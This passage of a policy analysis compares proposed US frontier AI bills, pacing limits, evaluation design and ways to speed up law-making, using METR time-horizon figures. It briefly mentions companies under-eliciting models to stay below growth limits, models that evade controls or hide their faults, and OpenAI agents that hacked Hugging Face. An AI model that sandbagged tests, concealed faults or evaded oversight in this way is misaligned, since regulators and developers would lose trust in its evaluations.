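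Under FRONTIER, an independent organisation would also examine the model, but the model would not have to meet a binding federal standard. The company could go ahead in June unless the Commerce Department intervened. To do so under the bill's July wording, officials would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a model whose filters usually work might not present one. California and New York could still enforce their own laws, as under the other two bills.

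For a company, the main difference between the bills is who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence about a model is unclear, licensing keeps it off the market, while a power to block leaves it on sale until officials have made their case. SAFE falls in between, because the company has to meet a standard but does not need a licence.

### The pacing clause

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. Its draft would let CAISI require developers to "specify" limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them, and to keep to those limits. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

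If "specify" means that each company writes its own bounds, the clause could have the same weakness as California's SB 53, which sets no minimum level of safety. CAISI would need the power to reject bounds that are too generous.

It would also need a way to measure growth. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. Suppose the law bars a company from more than doubling its best model's horizon within six months, and the company's old model measured 12 hours and its new one 30. That is growth of 2.5 times, a violation. But METR's range for a model that measured 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the old model's true horizon was 20 hours and the new one's was 30, growth was only 1.5 times and the company complied. Errors that affect both models, such as a general mistake about how long the tasks take people, largely cancel out, but the uncertainty from having too few hard tasks does not.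 That uncertainty is greatest for the models CAISI would be regulating.

A broader measure would combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. In its simplest form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores one half. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, so a regulator could keep using it as old benchmarks become too easy.

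The resulting number still has no natural unit. *General capability* argues that the relation between a benchmark score and the ability people care about "could be almost anything". An autopilot may be useful only if its score is within a fraction of a per cent of perfect, whereas a model that makes scientific breakthroughs is valuable even if it rarely succeeds. A limit of ten points a year could therefore permit a dangerous jump in one ability and forbid a harmless improvement in another. Separate limits for hacking, biology and AI research would be easier to defend than a single limit on general capability.

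Growth limits also give a company close to its limit a reason to want a low test score, whereas developers normally try to get the highest score they can. The company could lower its score by putting little effort into drawing out what the model can do. The clause therefore relies heavily on SAFE's embedded evaluators, government staff inside the company who could run the tests themselves. A company also learns how capable a model is only after training it. If the model exceeds the limit, the company has already broken it by then, and CAISI can only restrict the model's use.

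Limits on inputs avoid most of these problems. A company knows in advance how much computing power it will use, and inspectors can compare its figures with its chips and electricity bills. A cap on training compute alone would miss gains from better methods, which is where AI researchers help most. A cap on the computing power a company uses for experiments would target those gains more directly. Experiments already compete for scarce computing power, as Davidson pointed out, so it would tighten an existing limit. The drawback is that safety researchers run experiments too, and CAISI would have to decide which experiments count toward the cap.

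Amodei prefers a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period is much easier to check than a rate of growth, because inspectors need only two dates. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, 14 days is about an eighth of a doubling and 90 days is a little over four-fifths. But the company's previous model can keep doing research during the wait, so the use of AI to improve AI slows but doesn't stop.

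Human oversight is the hardest part to define. Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a company automates research when a coding agent improves its training software, or when an agent runs experiments and picks the best results. Many developers already do the first. An engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day is technically overseeing them, but probably not in any meaningful sense. CAISI could list decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving agents access to a new cluster, and require a named person to approve each one after a minimum review time. This would not affect most daily work and would give inspectors a record to check.

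Congress could start by collecting information through the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors without human help. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a response to the employees' open letter of July. CAISI would learn which measures work before it had to set a limit, but monitoring alone would not slow AI development.

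The usual objection to any such limit is that China would not follow it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restraint would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is true, but American restraint slows China less if Chinese laboratories can do more by themselves, and nobody outside them knows how much they can do. The paper also defines pacing differently from SAFE, as influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed. A rule based on that definition would be easier to enforce because it would need one measurement instead of two.

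### Eighteen months

Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. Models can now complete tasks that take a working week, and by then they would complete tasks that take more than half a year. Even if progress were much slower, CAISI would be writing rules for models quite unlike the ones its staff could test.

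The wait isn't obviously excessive, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and hear objections to them. Neither Biden's Commerce Department nor Europe's standards bodies finished comparable work in time. But some duties don't need standards. California gave companies three months to prepare for SB 53, and they now report serious incidents under it. Congress could require incident reports nationwide and protect whistleblowers almost as quickly. It could also let government evaluators in early, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside evaluators.

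SAFE would almost immediately let the Commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, a power the sponsors intend for "a serious and immediate danger". This is a sensible precaution, but for well over a year the secretary would have the power without the federal standards that could later guide its use. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which the public could not read, shows the risk. The sponsors promise due process, and to provide it from the first day they would need to require published reasons and a hearing within days of each order.

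### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic proposed a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would have to prove this to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

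Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports several objections from safety advocates and lawyers. Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any federal standard, so they could compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The laboratories could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The court would have to weigh how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Anthropic's draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the states would lose their own frontier laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

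Hashim adds that the draft arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is plausible for the states, because Anthropic wrote the preemption clause to keep their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. For the federal government, it would depend on whether the Commerce Department could still use export controls as it did in June.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the June letter and its dispute with the Pentagon. But Congress could still protect companies if it let Commerce halt a model for a week or two, required a judge to review the order in that time, and told the judge to weigh harm on both sides. An imminence test is also a poor fit for some of the dangers Amodei describes, because a model that hides its faults well may look safe until shortly before it does damage.

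Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on companies' security, and it dealt with escaped models and automated AI research better than the original FRONTIER Act did. An Anthropic spokesperson defended it as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit on self-improving AI, so Congress should probably not treat the October draft as Anthropic's final position.

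### Who should test the models?

SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on a laboratory for their fees, and they could see classified information about threats. Finding enough of them would be difficult, and a shortage would mean either hasty tests or long queues. Britain hired a strong team in a few years, so it can be done, but American laboratories pay extremely well and are competing for the same people. Support for a stronger CAISI extends to the industry, where one frontier developer proposed in June that it become the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan draft, published the same week, would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Axios reported.

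Independent verifiers could expand faster and would not answer to the president, but they would need customers, which could make them lenient. The July version of FRONTIER, unlike Anthropic's draft, required verifiers to meet standards and hold a licence, so a regulator could remove those that were too lenient. In the June draft, CAISI would have issued the licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Verifiers might also expose trade secrets, though confidentiality rules could prevent much of this.

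The most serious objection to licensing is that it gives officials power over companies they dislike. A government that declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk over two contract terms might also delay the company's licence. MONITOR's supporters can reply that the administration already controls releases in practice. A statute would give companies more protection than they have now if it included criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, but without them it would only make the present arrangement permanent.

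Combining government staff and private verifiers would reduce the weaknesses of both. Verifiers could do routine assessments while CAISI repeated a sample of them and tested the most capable models itself. A verifier that kept passing models that CAISI failed could lose its licence.

### Prospects in 2027

None of the bills could realistically pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unfinished bills expire then, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

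Democratic leaders will control the timetable from January, which removes one obstacle, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Republican support. Obernolte supported federal safety rules because they would replace state ones, and Trahan lost his sponsorship when she gave up preemption. But Maloy backs SAFE partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states", and Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, has called preemption a "non-starter". A bill that leaves state laws in place may therefore attract a different group of Republicans. Nathaniel Moran, who asked for a red line at the China committee's hearing in 2025, now argues that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

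President Trump is the larger obstacle. He opposes binding rules and a slowdown, and SAFE includes both. If every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. He might find MONITOR easier to accept because his administration already reviews models before release, but a statute would limit his discretion over those reviews. Timing could also matter, because if SAFE became law in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends, and the next president would do most of the enforcing.

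Democrats could attach a bill to the annual defence act. Legislators would be more reluctant to reject that act than a separate AI bill, and a president would find it more awkward to veto. Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. But attaching the bill would give legislators less time to examine it. The House adopted its AGI plan this way with almost no debate, and a licensing regime or a limit on AI research would deserve much more debate than that.

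## What the cases share: how long law took, and designs meant to shorten the delay

The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 bound Anthropic on the evening it arrived. The European Commission could not fine a developer of frontier models until more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. The table compares these and ten other rules or attempted rules. "First binding duty" is the first date a company or agency had to do something.

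| Rule | What prompted it | First text | Adopted | First binding duty | Later reversal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT | April 2021, without these rules | May 2024 | August 2025 | No fines until August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | No single event | April 2021 | May 2024 | Originally August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
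| Colorado's AI discrimination law | No single event | April 2024 | May 2024 | None | Replaced May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Warnings of 2023 | February 2024 (SB 1047) | September 2025 | January 2026 | SB 1047 vetoed September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No single event | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Weakened March 2026 |
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Commission's report, November 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 | None known |
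| Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | 2024 (House bill) | November 2026 | November 2026 | None so far |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Anthropic's refusal, 26 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 3 March 2026 | March 2026 | Courts disagree |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | Release of Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Lifted or relaxed by late July |
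| British law on frontier models | Labour's promise, 2024 | None | None | None | Minister opposed it, December 2026 |
| Federal law on frontier models | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | June 2026 | None | None | None passed by early December |

### Delay measured in doublings

METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, offers a rough way to compare these delays with the pace of AI. If a delay lasts T months and the horizon doubles every d months, it doubles T/d times during the delay and grows by a factor of

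2^(T/d)

The EU proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its first duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, about 51 months later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI models' time horizon doubled roughly every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon doubled about 7.3 times during the delay, growing by a factor of about 160. The next table repeats the calculation for other delays and for the newest doubling time, 3.6 months.

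| Delay | Months | If d = 7 months | If d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 | 7.3 doublings, factor 160 | 14.3 doublings, factor 20,000 |
| ChatGPT to the same duties | 32 | 4.6 doublings, factor 24 | 8.9 doublings, factor 480 |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's first duties | 23 | 3.3 doublings, factor 10 | 6.3 doublings, factor 80 |
| Waiting period for most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 | 2.6 doublings, factor 6 | 5 doublings, factor 32 |
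| Mythos Preview to Trump's June order | 2 | 0.3 doublings, factor 1.2 | 0.6 doublings, factor 1.5 |

The factor of 20,000 applies to a law that a legislature starts now and finishes as slowly as the EU did, if AI progress continues at its latest pace for more than four years. It doesn't apply to the period from 2021 to 2025, when progress was mostly slower. Under that scenario, models that can now do a week's work would end up doing tasks that take a person about four centuries. Nobody could test that, so the formula is of little use over such a long period.

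Small differences in the doubling time also change the factors a lot. METR's 7 months is rounded from 196 days, and the unrounded figure raises the EU's factor from 160 to about 250. Over 18 months, an error of up to 10% in either direction in the newest doubling time would put the factor anywhere between 23 and 47. In January, METR also estimated doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which would give factors of about 18 and 70 over the same period.

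METR's revised measurements put the time horizon of the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released five days after the EU's duties began, at 214 minutes. That growth of about 60 times in 29 months falls between the 17 times that a 7-month doubling time would give and the 256 times that a 3.6-month doubling time would give.

Even an exact factor would not show how outdated a law is. As Fithian found, equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, and the tasks used to measure it are tidier than most work. Naam compares an extrapolated 80%-success horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026 with a figure for real work inside OpenAI that comes to about 12 minutes, and finds that the gap is growing.

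A law's age matters less than what it refers to. The EU's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, and legislators replaced the list with a general definition before passing the AI Act. Broad rules last longer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of European data protection law, which has no specific rules for security cameras but applies to them because they record personal data. A duty to test the most capable models and report serious incidents can likewise apply to a model from 2023 or one from 2030, though officials have to update the tests.

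When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California had an AI law, SB 53, that was less than seven months old, and a consumer law that was decades older. State officials concluded that the hack did not fit SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and the attorney general sued under the consumer law. By the doubling count, SB 53 should have been much better suited to the case.

### What made rules fast, and what made them last

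Executive action was fastest. Biden signed his order eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Trump signed his two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Hegseth took only days to designate Anthropic. Britain could create its testing institute quickly because ministers did not need an act of Parliament.

Legislatures were faster when somebody had already written most of the text or when the subject was narrow. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after Wiener added its main disclosure duties, which drew on an earlier bill and an expert report. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which mostly changed dates, took eight months. But a finished draft was not enough for Hawley and Blumenthal, who lacked support from congressional leaders and the president.

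There is less evidence on durability. By early December 2026, no American statute in the table had bound a frontier developer for a full year. Most of the rules that have survived a change of government or a serious attack were ones that opponents could remove only by winning a vote. California's law survived because the Senate voted down a moratorium and later attempts at preemption failed, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models survived the Omnibus. By contrast, the Commerce Department abandoned Biden's diffusion rule for chips four months after announcing it, without going to Congress.

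Statutes can fail too. Colorado's legislature passed its law in about a month and replaced it two years later, before it had taken effect. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the law applied to many ordinary businesses and required them to manage risks that are difficult to measure. SB 53 applies to a few large developers and mostly requires them to publish and report information, so fewer companies had a reason to fight it and the state did not have to write standards first. This helped with both speed and durability. But SB 53's narrow scope also means that it does nothing about biased hiring, the kind of everyday harm that Colorado and the EU were trying to prevent. A weak law may also last because nobody thinks it is worth repealing.

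The American and British testing institutes have both outlasted the governments that created them, because testing models is useful to a government whatever it thinks about regulation.

### Technical staff for legislators

Mike Johnson said in September that nobody in Congress knew what an AI law should look like. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own experts to advise it on such questions, in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

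The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took most of a decade to earn trust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 its first director had resigned, the Republican vice chair of its board had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board, which had six senators and six representatives split evenly by party, then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. The OTA put experts who disagreed on the same panels and gave Congress options instead of recommendations. In 1984 the OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

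According to the Federation of American Scientists, the OTA closed because too few members of Congress had ever used it. That made it an easy cut for the Republicans who won control in 1994 and wanted to reduce Congress's budget. OTA reports often took more than a year, so many arrived too late for a vote.

On 29 October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to create a similar body, the Congressional Office of Technology. They included Obernolte and Beyer, who disagree about how to regulate frontier models. Another sponsor, Sean Casten, said he could evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026). The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’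 tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and Congress's auditors and research service have meanwhile done some of the work.

The two-week deadline is a good response to the OTA's slowness, but the bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, which would pay for about 30 people at $200,000 each, whereas Britain's institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Some staff could be on leave from industry for up to a year, so they might advise Congress on rules for a company they were about to rejoin. Otherwise, the office would do little to weaken democratic control, because it could only advise.

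Two weeks is still too long for some decisions. A former congressional aide told the Brennan Center that staff often had time only to google a bill's subject before a vote. By early 2024 lobbyists could buy software marketed as able to search the whole defence act for provisions affecting their clients. Similar software could have alerted House members that the package of 54 amendments they were about to pass by voice vote included a plan for AGI.

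### Thresholds that officials can adjust

A legislature can also set a threshold and let officials change it. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department this power, New York has given an office the power to write rules, and the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act. SB 53 leaves any change in its threshold to California's legislature.

None of these powers has yet led to a new compute threshold. Officials may have been right to leave the figures alone, but they also have reasons to avoid changing a rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how revising a rule involves so many procedural steps and legal risks that American agencies often issue informal guidance instead, which is harder for the public to see or challenge.

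The legislature gives up some control because unelected officials decide whom the law covers. It can limit this by fixing a range, for example from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and letting officials move the threshold only within it. It can also require officials to review the threshold every six months and publish their reasons even when they leave it unchanged, so that it does not go out of date through neglect.

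### Sunset, sunrise and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Frazier, in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, recommends such clauses because laws tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. For instance, a rule that drivers must put warning triangles around a parked truck is an obstacle for driverless trucks.

Congress has used sunset clauses for powers it passed in a hurry. It set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced a debate, but Congress removed little and made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006. Sunset clauses can also end useful laws by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, despite support from both parties, because a budget dispute held up its extension.

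A sunset therefore helps whoever benefits when the legislature does nothing. If a safety duty expires after two years, its opponents only have to block the renewal, which is easy in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes. If a ban on state AI laws expires after three years, as in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Expiry dates suit emergency powers and preemption better than they suit incident reporting. For a lasting duty, a compulsory review with a guaranteed vote on changes is safer. At the newest doubling time, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so the first review should come sooner than that.

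Frazier also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which enforcement waits until the agency has staff, money and workable rules. The European Commission's original plan for postponing the high-risk rules was similar, though it had a final deadline. Without such a deadline, whoever controls the preparations can delay the law indefinitely, as Congress could by refusing to fund the regulator.

His third suggestion is to have some AI laboratories follow one set of testing rules and others a different set, then adopt whichever set works better. This could show which reports officials find useful or how much each test costs, but there are too few frontier laboratories and too few disasters to show which rules prevent them.

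### Duties triggered by measured capabilities

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model can do something specified, such as break into a well-defended network, so the legislature does not have to predict when that will happen. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends linking reviews to such thresholds instead of relying on one exhaustive statute. Trump's June order has a capability trigger for hacking, though the test is secret and the duties are voluntary.

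A legislature that ties a legal duty to a threshold of AI progress should not let the company decide whether it has crossed that threshold. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when progress in capabilities is, or looks likely to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, so Anthropic may have had grounds to disagree. But if the threshold had triggered a legal duty, Anthropic would have had to comply under Cotra's reading and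 not under its own.

The measurement error that would complicate SAFE's growth limits also affects a fixed threshold. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from 2 hours 50 minutes to a little over 12 hours. If a duty began at eight hours, the model would be exempt under the central estimate but covered under the top of the range. Using the top of the range is more cautious, and it gives developers a reason to support better tests, since a narrower range would exempt models that are clearly below the threshold.

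Better tests are hard to make. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

A compute threshold could determine which developers must have their models tested, and the results could determine what else they must do. A company would then know before training whether it faced testing, and a large model with no dangerous abilities would not need expensive safeguards. The threshold would still miss small models with dangerous abilities, so the regulator would also need the power to order tests of those.

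### Emergency powers that lapse unless ratified

A government may need to stop a model before its legislature can meet. An emergency power can allow this and then expire unless somebody else approves.

American law mostly leaves it to Congress to end emergency powers. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress can vote to end an emergency that the president has declared, but the president can veto its decision. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 instead requires ministers to win Parliament's approval. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can issue new ones.

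A similar rule for AI might let the Commerce Department halt a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within two weeks and Congress to approve it within two months. The law should also stop officials from reissuing a lapsed order on the same facts.

The main problem is that legislatures are often in recess. In mid-September 2026, the House left Washington for seven weeks. If the two months ran through a recess, an order could expire because nobody was there to vote, and a dangerous model would go back on sale. If only days in session counted, an order from mid-September could have lasted until after the election without a vote. Congress could solve this by requiring its leaders to call members back, or by letting the judge extend the order until they return. Even a well-designed emergency power works only before a model's weights are openly released, because no order can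 remove them from the internet afterward.

Ratification is also a weak safeguard if members are frightened or cannot see the evidence. A closed session would give them the evidence, but the public would still have to trust their judgment.

### The defence of slowness

All these designs assume that delay is a problem. Dickinson argues that legislators usually do more harm by acting too early than by waiting. He says new technologies from the printing press to the lift have caused wonder, then fear, then laws that favour established companies and discourage experiments. He would rather rely on general law about fraud, contracts and injuries, which courts adapt case by case. He wants new law to be "rare, modest, and general".

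His best argument is that legislators are unlikely to foresee whether a rule about generative AI will do more good than harm, given that the effects of alcohol are still in dispute after generations of study. One recent American review found that a single drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis and several cancers, while another linked moderate drinking to lower mortality overall. Once legislators turn a guess into law, companies have to follow the law even if the guess proves wrong.

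Dickinson also thinks haste helps the largest companies. California's legislature rushed through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter measure that voters were likely to approve, and used language from industry lobbyists. The law was vague in ways that suited large platforms, which could also more easily afford to comply than small competitors could.

These are good reasons to distrust detailed rules about new products. They are weaker reasons to oppose duties to test models and report incidents, because those duties give legislators the information Dickinson says they lack. Such duties are also easier to reverse than a rule that forces companies to redesign their products. The Brennan Center's argument for acting early is partly compatible with his, since the Center wants Congress to start by improving its own expertise.

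Courts have limits too, because they usually act after someone has been harmed. Dickinson can fairly point out that California needed no new AI law to sue OpenAI, but the state sued four months after the Hugging Face attack.

A slow legislature also does not guarantee stable, general law. While Congress held off on legislating, the administration governed AI through an unpublished letter and an accord that was only morally binding. Dickinson himself warns that informal action by officials is less transparent and less accountable than deliberate law-making.

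Slow law-making is easiest to defend when legislators use the time to find mistakes, and in these cases they often did not. The Senate spent the autumn of 2023 in closed forums that produced no bill to criticise. British ministers had not published their promised consultation a year after taking office. MEPs did use their time to change the Omnibus, although it was one of the fastest legislative processes in the table's three jurisdictions.
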